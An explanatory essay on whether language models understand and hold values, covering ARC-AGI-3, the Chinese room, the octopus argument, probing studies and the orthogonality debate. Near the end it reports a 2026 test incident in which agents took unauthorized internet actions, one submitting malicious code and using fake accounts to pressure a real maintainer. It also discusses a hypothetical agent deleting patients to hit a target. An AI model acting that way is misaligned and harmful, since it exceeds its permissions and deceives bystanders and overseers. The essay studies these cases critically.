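*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had different kinds of memory. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement in two months.

Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves doesn't make the 99.9% score a trick. The software that does this contains nothing about any particular game. A person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and we would learn little about their intelligence by wiping that memory after every move. ARC Prize's standard version is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score is more relevant to whether a machine can cope with a situation nobody scripted.

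A harness can also supply part of the method. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan moves by simulating them in the program. With this help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, though the researchers reran it at a higher setting on games where it had done badly and kept the better result. People chose this method, but the model still had to discover the rules.

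### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize found that, with both kinds of software taken together, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It also found that Astra turned an unfamiliar game into what ARC Prize calls a compact symbolic world model. Astra wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan ahead.

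Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of prior knowledge as well as experience, but action counts measure only experience within the game. A language model has taken in far more text than anyone could read, including a great deal about video games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude every large language model, and Astra's score would not measure its intelligence as Chollet defines it.

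That rule for interpreting the result seems too strict to me, and it would be hard to apply to people, who also arrive with years of experience of games and objects. But Astra's prior learning does limit the comparison. Astra learned these particular games more efficiently than most testers, but we don't know how efficiently it acquired the abilities it brought to them.

### Moving the goalposts

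ARC Prize has twice replaced a test that machines were beating, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. A critic could call this moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck noticed long ago that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking.

Chollet answered McCorduck in 2019. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably call that person intelligent. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers' intelligence. Critics who think the program itself is intelligent, he argued, confuse the process of acquiring a skill with its product. In his view, the only skill that could show that a machine is intelligent is learning new tasks across a broad range.

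This is a good answer about chess, but ARC was supposed to test that exception. Chollet's better defence is that he listed ARC's weaknesses before any machine had beaten it. He called it a work in progress, said he would keep adding tasks, and complained that its format was too rigid. He suggested letting the solver experiment and measuring how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 does something very similar, so the idea behind it predates the machines' successes on ARC.

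ARC Prize also accepts the old results. It describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current systems and one that could acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. If the gap shrinks, the test has to change to measure what remains. Making the test harder is fair as long as ARC Prize acknowledges that systems passed the earlier versions. But anyone who cited ARC in 2019 as proof that neural networks can't reason abstractly should now withdraw that claim, even though there is a new test.

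ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend in this way. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The earlier versions were striking because ordinary people found them easy. If most people can't do the new tasks either, a machine's failure won't show that it lacks something people have.

The Winograd case is different. The test's designers had set human-level accuracy as the passing mark, and they changed their minds about what it meant after machines reached it. They did so openly, and had evidence from other tasks that the models were weak. This was a retraction, and it was more honest than pretending the test had never been meant to settle anything.

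### What a pass shows about understanding

A high score on Winograd schemas shows that a model reliably interprets pronouns in short, carefully built sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model understands concepts such as size and fit, since it might handle them correctly here and fail when asked to pack a van. ARC has a similar limit. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. For the red and blue puzzle, we could ask the model to make a new example or pick out which of several grids breaks the rule.

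ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of an internal model. To play efficiently, a system has to predict what its actions will do in a game it has never seen, and Astra's notes set out the rules it was using. Zeng and colleagues' programs are even clearer evidence, because anyone can run one and compare its predictions with the game. These are still models even though they are partly in written text and not wholly in the network's weights, just as a person's map on paper is a model.

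However, Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, as long as it had the better memory. Astra therefore did not need lengthy written reasoning for most of its success, and the notes may show only part of how it plays. Finding the rest would require looking inside the network. An easier experiment would be to change one of a game's rules halfway through. A system that was using a model of the game should revise that rule when its predictions fail and keep the others.

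Neither test shows whether a machine consciously understands anything. Levesque and colleagues set aside objections about consciousness and accepted Turing's emphasis on behaviour, while Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. A machine could fully meet both standards whether or not it had any conscious experience of understanding.

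## The octopus argument and what language models contain

In its notes on an unfamiliar game, GPT-6 Astra recorded rules it had worked out by playing. But companies now train models on much more than text, so the notes don't show whether a system could learn what words are about from words alone. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that it could not. They built on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

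### Searle's Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the symbols by shape against the book and passes back the ones it prescribes. The book is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any of it. A computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

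The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorize the book and work outside the room, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics say he would then be running a second system in his head, which would understand Chinese even though he would not.

Searle's picture of a man with a book also makes the work seem smaller than it would be. He would need about 13,000 years to produce one token by hand from a model with 405 billion weights, at one multiplication per second. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about a process like that, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

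Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly, and Block assumes the same of his look-up machine, so no conversation, however good, could count against either argument. Bender and Koller don't make that assumption, so we can test part of their argument.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

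O manages small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept this. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

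Bender and Koller define their terms carefully. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to evoke. They define understanding as working out the intent from the expression. For "Open the window!", the intent involves a real window. Text supplies only the expressions, so they conclude that a system that learns only by predicting text can't learn this relation.

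The story combines this claim about meaning with a forecast that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". The forecast could be wrong even if the claim about meaning is right, because O could have given advice that saved A's life without ever having seen a stick.

Bender and Koller limited the argument to systems trained only to predict strings of text. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data also included photographs, or labels for how one text relates to another. The argument therefore doesn't cover most current chatbots. A fair test needs base models, which have been trained to predict the next token but haven't had the further training that chatbots receive.

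### Testing the forecast

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. A current model will usually advise A to back away slowly, look large, make noise and keep the sticks as a last resort. This is weak evidence that the model can handle new situations, because the web is full of advice about bears. The catapult is a better test, since A has just invented it. Programmers do something similar every day when they paste in code they have just written and ask a model what is wrong with it.

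The paper's clearest forecast is about arithmetic. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" five times and never gave eight, and Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". When they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had already described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four later base models got between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. However, arithmetic is an easy case for learning from text, because written sums contain nearly everything there is to know about sums, while text can only describe physical objects such as coconuts.

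Bender and Koller also predicted that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, would be unable to give a program's output. They reasoned that the code doesn't include information on how to run it. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues ran a similar test with 800 short Python functions. Code Llama, which Meta had trained to predict code, gave the right output for 46%, and GPT-4 got 81% when it wrote out its steps.

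GitHub contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from them. They thought the developer would first have to equip the system to recognise and interpret the tests, but ordinary next-token prediction seems to have been enough.

They also imagined a system given large amounts of English text and many photographs, but nothing to connect the two, and thought it could not answer questions about a picture. In 2025 Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to match words to images without any labelled pairs, by looking for the matching that best preserved the distances between items. For example, if "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "truck" in a language model, the clusters of pictures matched to those words should be similarly spaced in a vision model. For small sets of categories, this often worked better than chance. Answering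 questions about a photograph is much harder, but the result shows that text carries some information about which words go with which things.

The forecast has failed for arithmetic and code. Bender and Koller were wrong to treat the amount of text as irrelevant. They argued that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Descartes made much the same point about arrangements of parts. The answer to both arguments is that a system can compress what it has learned.

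### Can a model's words refer?

The claim about meaning is harder to refute, partly because of how Bender and Koller reply to possible counterexamples. They considered machine translation learned from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They said that if it became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who can always give that second reply is no longer predicting how well such systems will perform and is only making a claim about meaning.

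In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch attacks the thesis directly, using Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, I can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if I know almost nothing about him, because I got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Feynman. Koch argues that training extends such chains to the model, so its use of "Feynman" refers to Feynman too. He assumes for the sake of argument that the model has no mental states.

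If Koch is right, the octopus can refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one. That would answer the charge that a language model's words are empty, but it wouldn't show much understanding, since a parrot that repeats "Feynman" might be using a real name too. The remaining question is whether the language model also has an internal model of what its words are about.

### Stochastic parrots and new combinations

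*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical view its best-known name. Most of the paper is about other risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases in their training text. Its famous passage describes a language model as stitching together word sequences it has observed, according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. According to the passage, the resulting text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

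Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a way to test the stitching part. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) treats each short piece of text as drawing on several skills, such as using a metaphor or making an inference. A model that gets better at predicting these pieces must, on average, also improve at the skills and at combinations of them. They conclude that a model can become competent at combinations without having seen most of them in training.

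With 1,000 skills, the number of sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8 × 10^12

Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, which make 3 × 10^11 passages of 50 tokens each. Even if every passage showed a different set of five skills, the passages would cover less than 4% of the possible sets.

This calculation is slightly too favorable to the models. A passage that uses ten skills contains 252 different sets of five. If every passage did this, the same text could cover the whole list nine times. So the large number of combinations shows that most are new only if the skills are also rare.

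Arora, Goyal and colleagues allowed for this in a test called Skill-Mix, also from 2023. They chose about 100 skills and 100 topics that are uncommon in ordinary text. The model must write a few sentences that combine a randomly chosen topic with several randomly chosen skills. GPT-4, for example, wrote a duellist's boast that used a metaphor, a statistical argument, some everyday physics and the habit of blaming failure on circumstances.

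If each skill turns up in one passage in 100 and the topic in one in 1,000 (invented figures), and they occur independently, the chance that a passage contains five given skills and the topic is

(1/100)^5 × 1/1,000 = 10^-13

We would expect 0.03 examples among 3 × 10^11 passages, so the request is almost certainly new. This estimate assumes that skills are independent, but real skills are not, and some, such as metaphor and irony, probably occur together often. Still, GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while many smaller models did poorly with three.

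Language models did the grading and people checked only some of their marks, so the exact scores may be unreliable. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), gives better evidence because its researchers controlled part of the training. They trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models then got better at combining four or five.

These results count against the idea that a model can only stitch together sequences it has seen. But Arora and Goyal's guarantee covers only text like the training text, and even there a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations. Their theory also doesn't describe what the model contains.

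### Reading and editing a network's board

Researchers use probes and interventions to look inside a network. One network they have studied this way is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now. The network still learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

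At each move, the network's activity in a given layer is a list of 512 numbers, h. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, uses h to give each possible state of a square (black, white or empty) a score

score = w · h + b

and picks the highest. The researchers adjust w and b using positions where they know the answer, then test the probe on other positions. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. It took a probe with an extra layer to reach the 1.7% error rate. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from training and not from the probe.

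Neel Nanda later found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides and records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes worked very well when he trained them to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs". A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong thing.

Since a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, Li and colleagues also intervened. They adjusted h until the probe's output indicated that a disc had changed colour, ran the rest of the network, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network can't have been relying on memorised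 games from its training.

That is strong evidence of an internal model in one small network. It is compatible with the later finding that Othello-GPT works out the board with many local rules of thumb, because a record of the board can be accurate and useful even if the network does not use a single method to produce it.

### Directions from an impossible map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan and found that the networks' internal model of the streets was much worse than their performance. The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could usually identify the current junction, so both of the usual checks suggested that the networks had learned the map.

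The researchers then ran a stricter check. Two routes that end at the same corner can continue in the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. It should also distinguish between routes that end at different corners. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others at impossible angles.

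The faults mattered when the usual route was blocked. With detours at only 1% of the turns, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 67%, whereas a driver with an accurate map of Manhattan would find another way round.

Networks trained on random routes had more coherent maps than those trained on efficient routes. Efficient routes never include what happens after an inefficient turn, which would explain the difference. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where networks trained on random games had a more coherent model than those trained on championship games. The incoherent map was therefore partly a result of the training data, not a limit on what networks can learn.

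In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training to predict the forces, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formulas made no physical sense, and they changed from one set of solar systems to another.

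This is a fair test of whether the network had found Newton's law, but predicting orbits doesn't require the law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network may have learned the shapes of orbits, which would be a model of something real, though not of forces. Its model worked well on the task it was trained on but was of little use for a closely related one.

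### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks are small, and each learned only one task. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". They found that activity linked to the word "rabbit" was present before the model wrote any of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity linked to "green", the model wrote a line that led sensibly to "green".

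The intervention makes this convincing, as it did with Othello. Altering the activity changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, so the model was using that activity as a plan. The result also refutes a common argument that a system which produces one word at a time can't look more than one word ahead.

The same researchers examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from what people write about it, while learning a different method for doing the addition itself.

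Other models seem to divide the work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* found separate pathways for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read numbers like 147 as a single token. These models don't receive the digits separately, so they had to learn to separate them. Interfering with one pathway mainly changed the corresponding digit of the answer.

But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, had not learned general rules for addition. The model's method changed with the number of digits, whereas someone who understands carrying uses the same method for nine digits as for two and repeats it more times.

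*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the parts of a network don't always work well together. The researchers gave a model three-digit addition problems and used probes to try to read the answers from the model's internal activity. A probe that treated the digits as points on a straight line failed, but one that placed them around a circle, like hours on a clock, did much better. Probes could often recover the correct answer even when the model then gave a wrong one.

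The model may have contained the correct answer without using it, or the probe may have worked out the answer itself. The model's activity also contains the two numbers in the question, and a powerful enough probe might add them up. An intervention would help here too, because if the correct answer is in the activity, strengthening it should make the model get the sum right.

### The parrot authors in 2026

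Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, each published an update in 2026, according to the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026). Bender's is called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. Mitchell, who had signed the original as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", called hers *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. Her title is consistent with the 2021 paper, which applied the phrase to language models and not to AI in general.

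Bender has not accepted that the models understand. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she explains the phrase as "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to the term "AI". She argues that it lumps together separate systems built for separate purposes, such as folding proteins, playing chess and producing text, and so creates the "illusion of something that can learn flexibly".

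Bender is right that a protein program's success isn't evidence about a chatbot. But her objection doesn't apply to a single language model that converses, writes programs and proves theorems with the same weights. She distinguishes a system that works on new data, an algorithm that can be trained separately for many tasks, and a learner as flexible as a person. Current language models go beyond the first two, although this doesn't show that they are as flexible as a person.

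Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build and use them to do, without metaphors about cognition. This is often good advice. But a description of a taxi network's purpose would be the same whether or not its map was coherent, so we also need words for what is inside it. "Internal model" can be one of them if researchers say which probe or intervention would show it is there.

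Salvaggio defends a narrower reading of the paper, in which the famous passage is about what a model's text is grounded in, not everything the model contains. He allows that a model may have a simplified world built from how people write, without any contact with the state of our world. He finds it harder to accept that the text isn't grounded in a model of the reader, because developers use human feedback to fit replies to an imagined reader.

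On that reading, Othello-GPT is not a counterexample, because its board exists only in lists of moves. But the claim in the passage was that the text is not grounded in "any" model of the world. If changing a network's internal record of the board changes its moves to match, the moves are based on a model of something. Salvaggio's version avoids this objection by making a different claim, about contact with the world and about intentions.

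The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that "stochastic parrot" described models trained only to predict text, before developers did much of the further training they do today. But the phrase was too dismissive even of models trained only on prediction. GPT-3 could add, and Othello-GPT learned to track its board entirely from prediction.

### A patchwork of internal models

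The evidence supports the view that networks have real but local internal models. A network tends to learn the structure that was useful in training, such as who owns each disc or which word will rhyme. It does not necessarily learn to make these pieces consistent with one another. If training never required it to recognize that two routes lead to the same corner, it may treat them as leading to different places.

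Little is known about how patchy the largest current models are. The clearest failures come from small single-task networks or from language models that are now old, and nobody outside the companies can examine the best models in the same way. Broader training should help, as it did when a network was trained on random routes through Manhattan. It also helps for a model to write out the rules of a game as a program, as some did for ARC-AGI-3, because it can then check the rules against what happens and fix the parts that don't match.

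Patchiness also makes a model's competence harder to predict. We normally assume that someone who gives perfect directions across Manhattan could also find a way around a closed street. For a learned system, these may be separate abilities, so testers need to check routes with closed streets as well as the usual ones.

Bender and Koller thought that handling new situations requires a grasp of what words are about, and that nobody could get that grasp from text. The evidence counts mainly against the second belief. In the networks whose internal workings researchers have been able to examine, success with new cases often came with at least a partial internal model, and the taxi networks did badly where their model was wrong. So if understanding means having an internal model, it may still be necessary for handling new situations, and the networks have it in some areas. If understanding means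 conscious grasp, probes and interventions can't settle whether the networks have it, and the question Searle raised with his Chinese room in 1980 is still open.

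## Knowing human values and acting on them

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland argued that people follow ordinary talk because they have a stake in their own lives. The trouble with artificial intelligence, he wrote, is that computers "don't give a damn". An internal model of what words are about, however good, would therefore not have satisfied him.

One of Haugeland's examples is a fable in which a farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farm animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes that they forget the whole thing. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. Haugeland thought readers get the point because they have pride and attachments of their own. Knowing a lot about snakes and farms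 doesn't help. He concluded that only a being that cares who it is can care about guilt or death, and that only such a being can read.

Haugeland's version of the values claim is therefore that competence requires having concerns. It implies that a machine with no stake in anything will fail at ordinary language, but it does not rule out building a machine that cares.

Language models explain the fable easily, but this is poor evidence because the story comes from Aesop and people have been explaining it for centuries. New stories with the same point, such as one about two neighbours, a felled oak and a dead dog, are a better test, and current models can usually explain those too. A follower of Haugeland could reply that the models must then care about something. That is hard to claim of a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It will continue the farmer's speech or the snake's,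 depending on where the passage breaks off, so its skill doesn't seem to come from caring about either side.

### Loosemore's dopamine drip

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought competence would bring something like good sense about goals. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacked a popular story in which people tell a superintelligent machine to make everyone happy. The machine decides that happiness is a matter of brain chemistry and puts the whole population on a dopamine drip, ignoring their protests.

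1. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely good at understanding people and the world.
2. Such a machine would know that fallible programmers wrote its goal, as an attempt to express something they had in mind.
3. When its plan contradicts nearly everything people say about happiness, it has overwhelming evidence of a mistake, either in the wording of the goal or in its own reasoning.
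4. A machine that ignored such evidence here would ignore it elsewhere too, and would be too incompetent to be dangerous.

The fourth step makes this an argument about competence, not just an assumption that the machine is benevolent. If Loosemore is right, we can infer from a machine's skill in new situations that it won't pursue a goal to an absurd end.

### The reply that a machine may know and not care

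Most of the reply had been published before Loosemore's paper. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a device that brings about any outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be farther from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. You wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so. The story shows how much an ordinary wish leaves unsaid, and so how much a machine's goals would have to include before it could safely grant one. It isn't about a machine that understands us and ignores us, because the device has no mind.

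Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the general principle in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He allowed some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

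In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, applied this to machines that understand us, arguing that a machine may work out what its programmers wanted and still pursue the goal they gave it. He argued that telling it to adopt our real values once it could grasp them would carry the same risk, because programmers would have to write that instruction before the machine understood anything and could get it wrong like any other goal.

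MIRI's researchers have pointed out that people are in a similar position. We know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but knowing this gives nobody a reason to stop using contraceptives.

This reply defeats Loosemore's fourth step if the machine's goal is a fixed formula. Protests from people on the drip are evidence about what the programmers meant, but a machine whose goal is to raise dopamine levels has made no mistake judged by that goal, and it may predict the protests perfectly. Loosemore's argument is stronger when the machine receives its goal in English. A language model asked to make people happy interprets "happy" using everything it has learned about how people use the word, so misreading it as a brain chemical would be a failure of competence. Whether the model then acts on its interpretation depends on its training.

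### Knowing, stating and holding a value

A machine can know a value, state it in a form people can use, or hold it, meaning that the value guides what the machine does. A hypothetical case shows the difference. A hospital has an AI agent manage a waiting list of 620 patients and asks it to get the list below 500 by Friday. The agent notices that 150 of the patients have missed a phone call. Deleting those patients would cut the list to 470.

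The agent knows the relevant value if it has an accurate internal model of how patients and doctors would regard the deletion. This knowledge alone may help no one, because the agent might keep quiet about it or lie.

The system can state the value if it can score any plan it is given. It might give extra Saturday clinics 9 out of 10, phoning the patients again 8, and deleting them 1. A programmer could then write another program that rejects every plan scoring below 5.

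The agent holds the value if it acts on it when running the list itself. On Thursday night, the Saturday clinics have fallen through and deleting the names would meet the target. An agent that holds the value leaves the names alone and reports that it has missed the target. One that doesn't may delete them, even though it would have rated the same plan 1 out of 10 if asked.

Stating a value well enough for everyday use may also not be enough when a program searches hard for the best plan. Suppose the scorer gives full marks to one terrible plan in every 100,000, and that one plan in a million really deserves full marks (these figures are invented). A manager who asks about five ordinary plans has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of meeting a terrible plan with a perfect score. But a program that searches ten million plans for the highest score will find about

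10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 terrible plans with full marks

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 excellent plans with full marks

If it picks one of these at random, the chance that the plan is terrible is 91% (100 in 110). The scorer is as accurate as before, but the search selects for plans that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepted that they had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. But he said they had also considered those values hard to specify, meaning that it would be hard to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

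Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer. It also usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. In a 2017 talk, Soares had used as an example the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it fairly realistic for fictional AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at a task like that. He added that none of this would make an AI care about what it could describe.

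Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people approve of. In his view, the difficulty was getting something as complicated as human values into its preferences, and its ability to predict those values helps only a little with that. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well use them, but a lack of good bearings was never what stopped anyone from building one. He admitted, though, that he had not foreseen anything like GPT-4.

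Bensinger asked how anybody would use GPT-4's answers to solve part of the problem. He argued that an AI could also be programmed to call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody thinks that would help much. Another participant thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the system could have the full context every time.

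Soares said the hard part of specifying values was singling out a goal that would stay good when a powerful system pursued it as far as it could. Moral common sense, such as knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, was not the hard part. He also estimated that choosing the right goal was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, so even complete success there would not have changed his overall view much.

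Barnett pressed Soares to name something that people could do but models would not soon be able to do. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the indirect proposals researchers have since devised, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He said this example was only loosely related to the ability in question. Levine and colleagues' pre-1931 model shows that such a test is possible.

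The two sides were partly discussing different questions. Barnett was discussing whether values can be stated, while Yudkowsky kept returning to whether a machine would hold them, which Barnett had explicitly set aside. They also disagreed about what "human values" meant. Barnett meant roughly what people say when you ask them, but MIRI's researchers often meant what people would conclude after far more reflection than anyone has done. GPT-4 could be very good at describing what people say they value, and that still wouldn't be much evidence about what they would conclude after such reflection.

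Barnett was right about ordinary requests. Training on text produced a usable statement of everyday values as a by-product, earlier and with less effort than MIRI had suggested in its writings. But his standard was the judgment of an ordinary person, and nobody had shown that a scorer of that quality would remain reliable under a determined search for its errors.

### Testing models' moral judgment

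In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, where the maximum is 1. The scenarios came from earlier studies, so some may have been in the model's training text. The correlation also doesn't show whether the model was consistently harsher or more lenient than people.

In a later study, published in 2025, Dillion's group used harder cases. They asked GPT-4o for advice on dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who compared the answers rated GPT-4o's as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The result shows that people find a model's moral advice persuasive, but a well-written answer can persuade people even when it is wrong.

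Also in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, which matters for anyone who wants to use a model as a scorer. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, then "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet, contradicting its first answer. The models were also more biased than people towards doing nothing. All these models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

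In these experiments, the model only comments on somebody else's decision, so they don't test whether it holds a value. To test that, we need to see what the model does when it could complete its own task more easily by doing something wrong.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came across such a case by accident in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block such dangerous work.

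UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorized action on the real internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

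XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that faulty instructions in some challenges put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. The agents given those challenges could not complete them properly, just as the hospital agent on Thursday night had no acceptable plan that would meet its target. This helps explain why a model would look for another way, but the right response was to stop and report the problem.

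A defender of Mythos 5 could say that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. In its working notes, it called the people it dealt with "personas". AISI's first technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, said it was uncertain how far the model recognized that they were real. If the model honestly believed they weren't, the incident would show that it judged the facts poorly but would reveal very little about its values.

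### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation that could not affect anyone. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code. A long-running agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into this summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. With each version of the summary, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

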